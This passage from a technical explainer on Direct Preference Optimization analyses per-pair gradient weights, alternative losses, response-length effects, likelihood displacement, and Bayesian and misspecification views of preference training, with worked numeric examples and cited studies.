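| 1,000 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| 2,370 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

The last 10 nats take about eight times as many steps as the first 10. The slowdown is far sharper at a beta of 0.5, where the pair takes about 24 steps to go from −10 to 0 and about 610 more to reach +10.

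*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset for 1,000 epochs, much longer than developers normally would. The average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one grows from 11.7 nats after the first epoch to 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. If beta were 0.1, a pair whose lead had grown by the average amount since the first epoch would have a 1 − p of 0.014 after 100 epochs and less than 0.00001 after 1,000. The paper reports that easy pairs stop contributing to the update as a result, which polarises the contributions of different pairs.

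### What happens without the weight

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into two parts that help explain what the weight does. For one pair whose chosen response wins with true probability q, their result amounts to

loss = −(q − ½) beta h + KL(fair coin || coin with probability p) + a constant

The first part favours a larger margin whenever the chosen response wins more than half the time. The second measures how far the model's prediction is from a coin toss, so it is lowest at h = 0. With a single label, q is 1, so the first part pushes the margin up with a constant force of beta/2, and the second pulls it towards zero with a force of beta(p − ½). The net upward force is beta(1 − p). When the model misranks the pair, p is below one half and both forces push the margin up.

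Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this weighting is important because a version without it can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, multiplying the second term by a coefficient alpha between 0 and 1. In the appendix, its summaries of two Reddit posts, sampled at temperature 1.0, soon start repeating "when" over and over. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this failure to the unconstrained minimisation of the rejected response's likelihood, and it led them to leave the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

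Two samples show that the failure can happen, but the paper gives no failure rate and doesn't state which alpha produced the samples. Only an alpha of 1 reproduces DPO's gradient direction with a constant weight. A smaller alpha also changes the balance between the two responses, so the comparison with DPO would no longer isolate the effect of the weight.

Even with an alpha of 1, the baseline removes more than the difference in weight between hard and easy pairs. The loss becomes −h, which has no minimum, so every pair keeps pushing the rejected response down at full strength throughout training. In Guo and colleagues' terms, only the first part of the loss is left. The reference model also drops out of the gradient, because its log-probabilities enter DPO's gradient only through p. The experiment therefore supports the need for something to slow the margin's growth, but it can't show that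 DPO has to give harder pairs more weight. A cleaner test, which Rafailov and colleagues do not report, would replace each pair's 1 − p with the average over the batch. That would still slow the margin's growth while weighting all pairs equally.

### Weights under other losses

Other losses are a less drastic change, since they alter the shape of the weight but still reduce it once the implicit reward clearly favors the chosen response. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write a family of methods as f(beta h), where f is a loss function from the older literature on binary classification. Differentiating gives each pair a weight of −beta f′(beta h). The table covers the six functions they list, with z = beta h. Its last four columns divide each weight by that of an undecided pair under the same loss.

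| Loss | f(z) | Weight | z = −4 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | beta(1 − p) | 1.96 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | beta if z < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2 beta(1 − z) | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2 beta max(0, 1 − z) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | beta exp(−z) | 54.6 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.14 |
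| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | 2 beta p(1 − p)² | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.10 |

The largest differences are on the left, among badly misranked pairs. One such pair can dominate a batch under the exponential loss, while the Savage loss gives it almost no weight. The Savage weight peaks where p is one third and falls on either side, so it is concentrated on pairs near the boundary. Tang and colleagues note that this loss has a record of robustness to outliers. It isn't convex, although they group it with convex losses. A convex loss can't give a pair less weight as its margin becomes more negative.

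Tang and colleagues focus on pairs where the chosen response is already well ahead. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep a small positive weight at every margin, so training keeps increasing the margin. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop increasing it at a reward margin of 1, and the squared loss reduces the margin once it exceeds 1. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' three-response problem, where labels never conflict, losses whose weight stays positive kept raising the probability of the winning response, while the others kept the policy closer to the reference model.

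Tang and colleagues approximate each smooth loss f by its first two derivatives and find that, near h = 0, it behaves like the squared loss with beta multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is ½ for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs roughly twice the beta to restrain the policy equally at the start of training. The factor is also the rate at which the relative weight starts to fall. When the reward margin grows from 0 to 0.1, DPO's weight falls by about 5% and the squared loss's by 10%.

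Tang and colleagues tested whether the shape matters in practice by training summarisation models with all six losses over a range of betas. They ran each for 20,000 steps and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps with an 11-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for the true preferences. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, peaking at similar heights and KL divergences. The best beta was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the rest. They also used a PaLM 2 model to judge summaries of 2,000 test examples. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of beta mattered more than the choice of loss.

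The hinge result is the most informative about the unlikelihood baseline. The hinge loss weights every pair equally until its reward margin reaches 1, and it didn't produce a distinctly worse model. This suggests that a limit on the margin is what prevents degeneration, and that finely graded weights favouring hard pairs aren't needed to prevent it. But the comparison covers one summarisation task, and it may have had few pairs in the range of margins where the weights differ most, since every pair starts with a margin of zero and training pushes margins upwards.

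### The length of the gradient

A pair's influence on the model also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies, ∇ log pi_theta(y_w|x) − ∇ log pi_theta(y_l|x). Two pairs with equal weights can have vectors of very different lengths.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports gradient norms, the length of the gradient across all trainable parameters. On the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain stochastic gradient descent, a larger beta generally gave a larger norm, as expected from the factor of beta. But the norm also rose during each run, and in two experiments it grew by three to four orders of magnitude. A pair's weight starts at beta/2 and can't exceed beta, so it accounts for at most a doubling. The rest must come from longer vectors or from pairs whose vectors increasingly point the same way. Some of these runs used betas as low as 0.000001,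 far below normal practice. At that beta, 1 − p stays near one half unless margins reach hundreds of thousands of nats.

The variation comes partly from the softmax function, which language models use to turn a score for each token in the vocabulary into a probability. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 0.01 when the token has probability 0.99, and 0.99 when it has probability 0.01. An improbable response therefore tends to produce a larger gradient than a probable one.

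A pair's weight does not account for how improbable its responses are. A rejected response can be wildly improbable under both the policy and the reference model and still have a log-ratio near zero. If the chosen response's log-ratio is also near zero, the pair's weight is about beta/2, the same as at the start of training, even though the model would almost never generate the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, calls such responses easy negatives. It finds that the factor 1 − p often fails to suppress their part of the gradient, which remains disproportionately large and noisy.

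### Response length

Response length also affects the weight, because h sums log-ratios over tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.05 nats and lowered that of each rejected token by the same amount. If both responses have 20 tokens, h is 2 nats, and at a beta of 0.1, 1 − p is 0.45. If both have 200 tokens, h is 20 nats and 1 − p is 0.12. The longer pair loses most of its weight even though its log-probabilities changed by the same amount per token as the shorter pair's.

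When the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, h can move without any change in preference. If the policy's log-probability rises by 0.05 nats on every token, a pair with 100 chosen and 60 rejected tokens gains a margin of 2 nats. A pair with the lengths reversed loses 2 nats and becomes misranked.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO-trained models write much longer answers than those in their training data. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long. Smaller betas produced longer answers. To correct this, Park and colleagues add alpha times the length difference, chosen minus rejected, to the reward margin inside the loss. They describe the effect as a learning rate for each example. If p is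 0.5 before the adjustment, an alpha of 0.01 lowers 1 − p to 0.38 when the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and raises it to 0.62 when the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter.

With this term, models trained at small betas matched the answer length of ordinary DPO models trained at 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. But the lengths of the training pairs explain only part of the problem. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, yet length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policies generated. The weights apply only to the recorded pairs, so they cannot correct a bias that appears in new answers.

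Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's length sensitivity to its gradient. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that the less probable response has the larger derivative. They conclude that DPO acts more strongly on the longer response, since longer responses are usually less probable. However, this result depends on the choice of variable. With respect to the log-probabilities, the derivatives are −beta(1 − p) and +beta(1 − p), which are equal in size regardless of the responses' lengths. Both calculations give the same update to the model's weights, because a response's small probability cancels its large derivative. Length still affects that update because a longer response contributes more token gradients.

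Liu, Bai and colleagues' remedy does not depend on the disputed argument. They raise the probabilities of the tokens beyond the shorter response's length to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks those tokens' share of both h and the gradient. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, they report answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's and better benchmark results.

### When both responses lose probability

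Both responses in a pair share one weight, so the weight does not determine whether the margin grows because the chosen response becomes more likely or because the rejected one's probability falls further. In the GPT-2 Medium experiment, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats between the first and the thousandth epoch, while that of the rejected responses fell by 178. The margins grew and the weights shrank, even though the model became far less likely to produce the responses that people had preferred.

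The chosen response's probability can fall even when training succeeds, an effect *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This is not always harmful, since the lost probability may go to answers that are just as good. But the paper also reports catastrophic cases, even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on both training and test data, and identifies similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important factor.

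Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's log-probability to what they call likelihood underdetermination, meaning that the loss doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. Once the margin is large, the pair's weight approaches zero, and its gradient is too small to raise the chosen response's probability again. This explains why DPO doesn't correct the fall, but something else must cause it to begin.

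Kim and colleagues looked for the cause in interactions between pairs. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and another with a similar meaning gained probability, while the rejected response lost it. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to updates for one response changing the probabilities of others with related meanings. But interference between pairs cannot be the full explanation, because *Unintentional Unalignment* reports displacement with a single prompt, over a longer training run.

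Another explanation is the push against the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already improbable output moves most of the freed probability to the most probable output. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, where the second is the chosen response and the third is the rejected one. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores, applied only to push down the rejected token, changes the probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so the chosen token also loses about half its probability.

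DPO also raises the chosen token's probability, which in this example more than makes up for the drop, so that probability ends at 0.21. But full responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's tokens in contexts where it isn't raising a chosen token, and the shared network weights can carry this effect back to the chosen response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the resulting pattern as probability collecting on high-confidence outputs while both labelled responses become less likely, with the steepest drops where probability was already low.

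To remedy this, Guo and colleagues group all unlabelled responses into one artificial response, whose probability is whatever remains after the labelled ones, and include it in the part of the loss that restrains the policy. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the artificial response becomes more likely and the loss rises. In their experiments, the method reduced the fall in probability and performed as well as DPO or better.

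## The trained policy as a posterior distribution

Bayes' theorem revises probabilities in light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products to sum to one. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective has the same form, since it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r(x,y)/beta) and divides by Z(x). A year before DPO appeared, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this policy is a Bayesian posterior and doesn't just share its form.

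### Responses as hypotheses

Korbak and colleagues treat the possible responses as hypotheses, the reference model as the prior, exp(r/beta) as the evidence supplied by the reward, and the optimal policy as the posterior. To turn the evidence into a probability, they define a yes-or-no event, optimality, that has probability exp(r) for a given response. Rewards must then be zero or negative, so that no probability exceeds 1. For instance, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

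Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Posterior, beta 5 | Posterior, beta 1 | Posterior, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At a beta of 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing them by their sum of 2.79 gives the fifth column.

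Filtering responses from the reference model produces the same distribution. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes exp(r) equal to 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and leaves the posterior unchanged because Z shrinks by the same factor. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each with that probability, we keep 38% of them, and their distribution matches the column for a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.5, each response must pass the same check twice, so A is kept only 2% of the time. Statisticians call a posterior tempered when its evidence is raised to a power other than 1. Here the power is 1/beta, so a beta of 0.1 counts the evidence ten times and a beta of 5 takes its fifth root.

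As beta approaches zero, all the probability moves to C. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also cite a method that matches a target distribution without maximising a reward and performs about as well as RLHF, and conclude that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success.

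In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues dispute the justification for the penalty. They argue that the RLHF objective still encourages degenerate, deterministic solutions and that DPO inherits the problem. Each position is right in a different case. With finite rewards and a positive beta, the posterior gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model does. But if the labels for a pair always agree, the fitted reward difference and the evidence are both infinite.

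### The variational step

For a language model nobody can compute Z, so training has to approximate the posterior. Variational inference does this by searching a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is such a search. Rearranging the identity from DPO's derivation gives, for any policy pi,

log Z(x) = E_pi[r(x,y)/beta] − KL(pi || pi_ref) + KL(pi || pi_r)

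where pi_r is the posterior. The last term is never negative, so the first two together can't exceed log Z, and statisticians call their sum the evidence lower bound. It is also the KL-penalised objective divided by beta, so raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior.

In the example with a beta of 1, log Z is 1.03. A policy that matches the reference model has an average reward of 0.70 and a divergence of 0, so its bound is 0.70. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, so its bound is 0.39. The posterior has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, so its bound is 1.03, which equals log Z.

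This argument covers the second stage of RLHF, where a reward model already supplies r. DPO instead derives a reward from the policy, and every policy is the posterior for its own implicit reward. Being a posterior is therefore weak evidence of the quality of DPO's result, which depends on whether the labels identify the right reward.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on hyperparameters such as beta. It explains what a beta of 0.1 does to the evidence but gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.01. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the idea to pretraining. Models learn to imitate Internet text conditioned on a score for how well it fits human preferences, which he found more effective than using feedback only during fine-tuning.

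### The margin as a log Bayes factor

A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. In the example, the reference model's odds of C against A are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At a beta of 1, the posterior odds are 2.96, so the Bayes factor is 7.39 and its natural logarithm is 2.

The log-ratio margin h is this logarithm. Rearranging its definition gives

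h = log[pi_theta(y_w|x)/pi_theta(y_l|x)] − log[pi_ref(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x)]

which is the log posterior odds minus the log prior odds. At the optimum, h equals the reward difference divided by beta. The table takes C as the chosen response and A as the rejected one.

| Beta | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Bayes factor | h | beta h | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.49 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 |
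| 1 | 0.4 | 2.96 | 7.39 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.8 | 54.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

The policy uses the evidence raised to the power 1/beta. DPO undoes this tempering by predicting the label from beta h, which counts the evidence once. The predicted preference probability p is therefore the probability a Bayesian would assign to C over A after starting from even odds and seeing the evidence once.

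*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats DPO as a problem of estimating likelihood ratios. It notes that the ratios between responses' probabilities uniquely identify the target policy, without a reward model or Z.

In these terms, a pair is misranked when the evidence implied by the policy favours the rejected response, and undecided when that evidence favours neither response. A pair's weight does not depend on the prior odds unless developers give the reference model its own coefficient, as Cho proposes.

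### Changing beta after training

Because beta enters the posterior only as a power, one trained model contains the others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the best policy for a new value, beta/lambda, is a geometric mixture of the reference model and the best policy for beta:

pi_(beta/lambda)(y|x) is proportional to pi_ref(y|x)^(1−lambda) × pi_beta(y|x)^lambda

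A lambda of 0 gives the reference model and a lambda of 1 gives the trained one. A lambda above 1 extrapolates, as if beta had been smaller. Lambda multiplies every margin h. With a lambda of 2, the example's posterior for a beta of 1 becomes 0.18²/0.5, 0.29²/0.3 and 0.53²/0.2, which rescale to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. This is the posterior for a beta of 0.5.

Mixing whole responses would again require a sum over all possible strings, so the method mixes one token at a time. At each step, it adds lambda times the trained model's token scores to (1 − lambda) times the reference model's, then applies the softmax function. This is an approximation, because it ignores what can follow each token. Suppose both models give two possible first tokens, P and Q, a probability of 0.5 each. After P, the reference model splits evenly between two endings, while the trained model gives one of them 0.9. After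 Q, both models split evenly. With a lambda of 2, the exact mixture raises the probability of P to 0.62, because P leads to the ending that the trained model makes more likely, but the token-by-token version leaves it at 0.5.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5-Large model by reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1, used lambda to approximate betas from 0.2 to 0.01, and trained separate models at those values. A PaLM 2 model judged responses to 1,000 test prompts. The mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even where lambda was above 1, and both did better at a beta below 0.1 than at 0.1.

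They also applied the method to Zephyr-7b, an existing chat model trained with DPO at a beta of 0.1. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at a lambda of 0 and a warning at 1. At 10 it still refused, but its sentences were becoming incoherent. This shows that lambda controls a DPO model's behaviour, but a comparison with models retrained at other betas would be stronger evidence. DPO's theoretically optimal margin, logit(q)/beta, scales exactly as the method assumes, but developers stop training before the margins reach that optimum, so a DPO run at a smaller beta need not match the mixture.

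Running two models doubles decoding time and memory, so Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a promising beta and then retraining only at that value.

### The differential information distribution

Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given and derive the policy. In *Differential Information Distribution*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) start with a target policy and ask what evidence would turn the reference model into it. They first published it in May 2025 as *Differential Information*. In the October revision, they present the work as a Bayesian perspective on DPO and add results on training dynamics and experiments with Qwen3-4B.

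The May version defines the central idea as follows. Let X be some information about a response, such as that it is safe, which depends only on the response and not on the model that wrote it. If learning X turns pi_ref into pi by Bayes' theorem, the probability of X given a response must be proportional to pi(y)/pi_ref(y). The differential information distribution is this ratio rescaled to sum to one:

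q(y) = [pi(y)/pi_ref(y)] / the sum of the same ratio over all responses

At a beta of 1, the ratios of posterior probability to reference probability for the three responses are proportional to 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Normalizing these ratios to sum to 1 gives q values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which represent the evidence without the prior.

Won and colleagues say that preferences encode this information when the probability of preferring one response to another is

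sigma(beta log q(y_w) − beta log q(y_l))

where q describes the update from the reference model to the target policy. Their theorem is that, for such data, fitting the labels recovers the target policy only if the reward has the form beta log[pi(y)/pi_ref(y)] plus a constant. This is DPO's implicit reward. The condition does most of the work, though. The rescaling factors in q cancel, so it amounts to assuming that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the target policy is optimal for the reward behind them. Rafailov and colleagues made the same assumptions, and Won and colleagues acknowledge that they recover the earlier result. What they add is that no other form of reward would do.

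They also describe a way of building data that meets the condition. Chosen responses come from pi_ref and rejected ones from another policy, pi_l, such that

pi_ref(y)/pi_l(y) is proportional to [pi*(y)/pi_ref(y)]^beta

where pi* is the target. This is the power law on which the theory rests, and it says that pi_l falls short of the reference model in the same way as the reference model falls short of the target. In the example, pi_l gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Consider a pair made up of A and C. The chance that C came from pi_ref and A from pi_l is proportional to 0.2 × 0.78, and the chance of the reverse to 0.5 × 0.04. Before rounding, the odds are 7.39 to 1, so C is the chosen response 88% of the time, exactly as the rewards require.

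Few real datasets arise like this, since a judge normally compares responses from similar sources. Won and colleagues defend the power law by tying it to an ordering of the three policies. They show that it holds for the two responses in a pair if the reference model improves on pi_l's log-probability margin whenever the target improves on the reference model's. But for a single pair, some positive beta will always fit two improvements in the same direction. The theorem about the reward needs one beta that fits every pair, which the ordering does not guarantee.

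A synthetic test used random scores for a set of classes, with the target and pi_l constructed to satisfy the power law with a beta of 1. DPO came closest to the target among the objectives compared, which included SLiC and SimPO. Because the data satisfied the power law by design, the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real preferences satisfy it too.

To answer that question, they trained Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They compared two rewards: DPO's log-ratio and beta log pi(y), which drops the reference model. A separate reward model scored the log-ratio version higher at betas from 0.02 to 0.2. They infer that the labels are better described as encoding the update than as encoding the target policy directly.

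The range of betas may have put the version without a reference model at a disadvantage. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared the same two rewards, also on a Mistral model and UltraFeedback, and found that this version worked best at a beta of 100. At that beta it still scored only 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, against DPO's 16.25, and its answers were about twice as long. DPO therefore still does better when the other version is better tuned, but this could also be because the reference model stabilises training, regardless of what the labels encode.

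A third reward uses Bayes' theorem more literally. It evaluates a response y by p(x|y), the probability of the prompt x given that response. For a fixed prompt, this is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so the method is equivalent to DPO with a reference model that is not given the prompt. It scored 13.63. A prior over responses seems to work better when it takes the prompt into account.

Won and colleagues also use the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, to explain what models learn. They report that high-entropy information helps with open-ended instructions and low-entropy information with factual questions. In the May version, they argue that high-entropy information flattens the policy, which would account for the chosen response losing probability during training. Their argument is qualitative and does not fit the case where training changes nothing.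 The ratio is then 1 for every response, so q is uniform and has the highest possible entropy, yet the policy is no flatter than before. The entropy estimates were also unstable, and they flagged one as a probable outlier.

### A prior over responses is not a prior over rewards

In the tempered posterior, the unknown is which response to give, and the reward is the evidence. To learn people's preferences by Bayesian methods, one would instead treat the reward of each response as the unknown and the preference labels as the evidence. The prior would then describe beliefs about those rewards before seeing any labels.

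| | Posterior over responses | Posterior over rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Which response to produce | How good each response is |
| Prior | The reference model | Beliefs about rewards before any labels |
| Evidence | exp(r/beta) | The preference labels |
| Effect of many more labels | The reference model keeps its influence | The prior's influence fades |

DPO's target policy belongs in the first column. DPO does not do Bayesian inference in the second column's sense, because it chooses one set of weights by maximum likelihood, keeps no distribution over rewards or weights, and has no term in its loss for a prior over either.

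As a result, the number of labels behind an observed preference frequency does not affect DPO's optimum. If people prefer the chosen response in 3 of 4 comparisons or in 750 of 1,000, the frequency is 0.75 and the optimal margin at a beta of 0.1 is 11 nats. Someone who started with a uniform prior over the preference probability would predict 0.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The larger dataset has more influence during training because more pairs contribute gradients, but the optimal margin is the same.

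Unlike a prior over hypotheses, the reference model also keeps its influence as data accumulates. Two people who disagree about a coin's bias will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, provided that neither has ruled out the truth. With DPO, unlimited labels would establish that the rewards in the example are 0, 1 and 2, but at a beta of 1 the policy would still give C a probability of only 0.53. If the reference model had started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the same labels would lead to 0.78. More labels make the estimated rewards more precise, but they don't give the rewards more weight relative to the reference model, because beta fixes that weight. For the reference model's influence to fade, developers would have to lower beta as the dataset grew.

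Liu, Liu and Cohan tested how much the choice of prior matters by changing the reference model while keeping the starting policy the same. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best beta for each combination.

| Policy in training | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

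The two replacement models scored 20.55 and 34.40 on their own. A stronger reference model helped when it came from the same family as the policy and hurt otherwise. In both successful cases the best beta was 1, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked when each model was its own reference. A large beta keeps the target close to the reference model, so part of the gain may have come from copying a better model. The Mistral policy scored slightly below its new reference.

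### When no available policy equals the posterior

The formula for the posterior assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that the original derivation of DPO gives every response its own adjustable probability. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing one response's probability also changes others. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that a language model may not be able to represent the posterior.

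*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, with unlimited labels, DPO selects from the implicit rewards the policy can express the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference, because every divergence can be zero at once. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

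They demonstrate this with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter, theta. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to exp(theta), exp(−theta) and 1, so raising A's probability relative to C's necessarily lowers B's. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. In the reference model, theta is zero and each response has a probability of one third. The table shows the optimum for different mixes of comparisons when beta is 1.

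| Training | theta | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all A against C | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all A against B | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 |

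When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but B, the best response, loses most of its probability. The policy becomes worse than the reference model it started from, even though the labels follow the true rewards and training reaches the exact optimum. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end with a lower average reward than the reference model. The divergence penalty is zero at the reference model, so any change that improves the objective must raise the average reward.

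Multiplying a pair's DPO loss by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as including the pair more often. A policy that could represent any distribution would still reach p = q for every pair, so reweighting would change only the speed of training. If a restricted policy cannot satisfy every preference, reweighting changes which ones it fails to satisfy. For example, tripling the loss on comparisons of A with C would move theta towards the harmful end of the table.

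It is less certain how much this matters for large models. The example has one parameter, and Gopalan and colleagues base their general analysis on a linear approximation around the reference model, which is accurate when beta is large. Developers often use small betas, which let the policy move further from the reference model. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* is also more favourable to DPO. It finds that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, RLHF incurs a constant extra error when the true reward lies outside the class its reward model can express, whereas DPO can avoid this error by tuning beta. The two results differ because Gopalan and colleagues assume that RLHF has learned the reward accurately and that only the policy is limited.

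Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset, which the loss adds to its implicit reward. A penalty pushes the offsets towards changes in reward that would not alter the policy RLHF produces, at least when the changes are small. The offsets can then account for the part of the labels that the policy cannot, so training does not have to distort the policy to fit that part.

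One experiment compared DPO with AuxDPO by training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and testing it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. In biology, DPO reduced accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%. AuxDPO's offsets also change each pair's p, and therefore its weight, and they could fit mistaken labels as well as preferences the policy cannot represent. The experiment supports the method, but it does not show that misspecification caused DPO's weaker results.

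## Bayesian models of uncertain labels and what they imply for weights

DPO treats every label as an accurate record of a preference, which leaves out several kinds of uncertainty. A label may reverse the labeller's actual preference, some labellers may be more sensitive than others to the same reward difference, and a single label gives little information about the size of that difference. A Bayesian model of any of these changes the likelihood or adds a prior, which changes the weight on each pair. The resulting weights differ most for pairs that the model misranks badly.

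### Labels that may be reversed

Errors are common in preference data. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise rate at 20–40%, whether the labels come from people or language models, and reports that a 10% rise in that rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

Suppose that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability epsilon, whatever the pair. Bradley–Terry already lets labellers prefer the worse response by chance, so epsilon covers additional errors such as misclicks. If the model gives probability p to a true preference in the direction of the label, the probability of the recorded label is

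m = (1 − epsilon)p + epsilon(1 − p)

and the loss is −log m. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability that the label is correct is

g = (1 − epsilon)p / m

In log-odds, this becomes logit(g) = beta h + logit(1 − epsilon). If epsilon is 0.1, the prior log-odds of a correct label are 2.2, so g falls below one half when the reward margin beta h is below −2.2, which is equivalent to p being below 0.1.

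The derivative of −log m with respect to h is −beta(1 − 2 epsilon)p(1 − p)/m, which simplifies to −beta(g − p). The weight is therefore beta(g − p), while DPO's weight, beta(1 − p), has 1 in place of g. The table divides both weights by beta and sets epsilon to 0.1.

| p | g | Noise likelihood, g − p | DPO, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
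| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The noise likelihood gives mildly misranked pairs the most weight and badly misranked ones very little. The weight peaks where the odds p/(1 − p) equal the square root of epsilon/(1 − epsilon). For an epsilon of 0.1, the peak is at p = 0.25, which corresponds to a margin h of −11 nats at a beta of 0.1 and −2.2 nats at a beta of 0.5. As epsilon increases, the peak gets lower and moves towards pairs with p near 0.5. At an epsilon of 0.2, it is at p = 1/3, as it is under the Savage loss.

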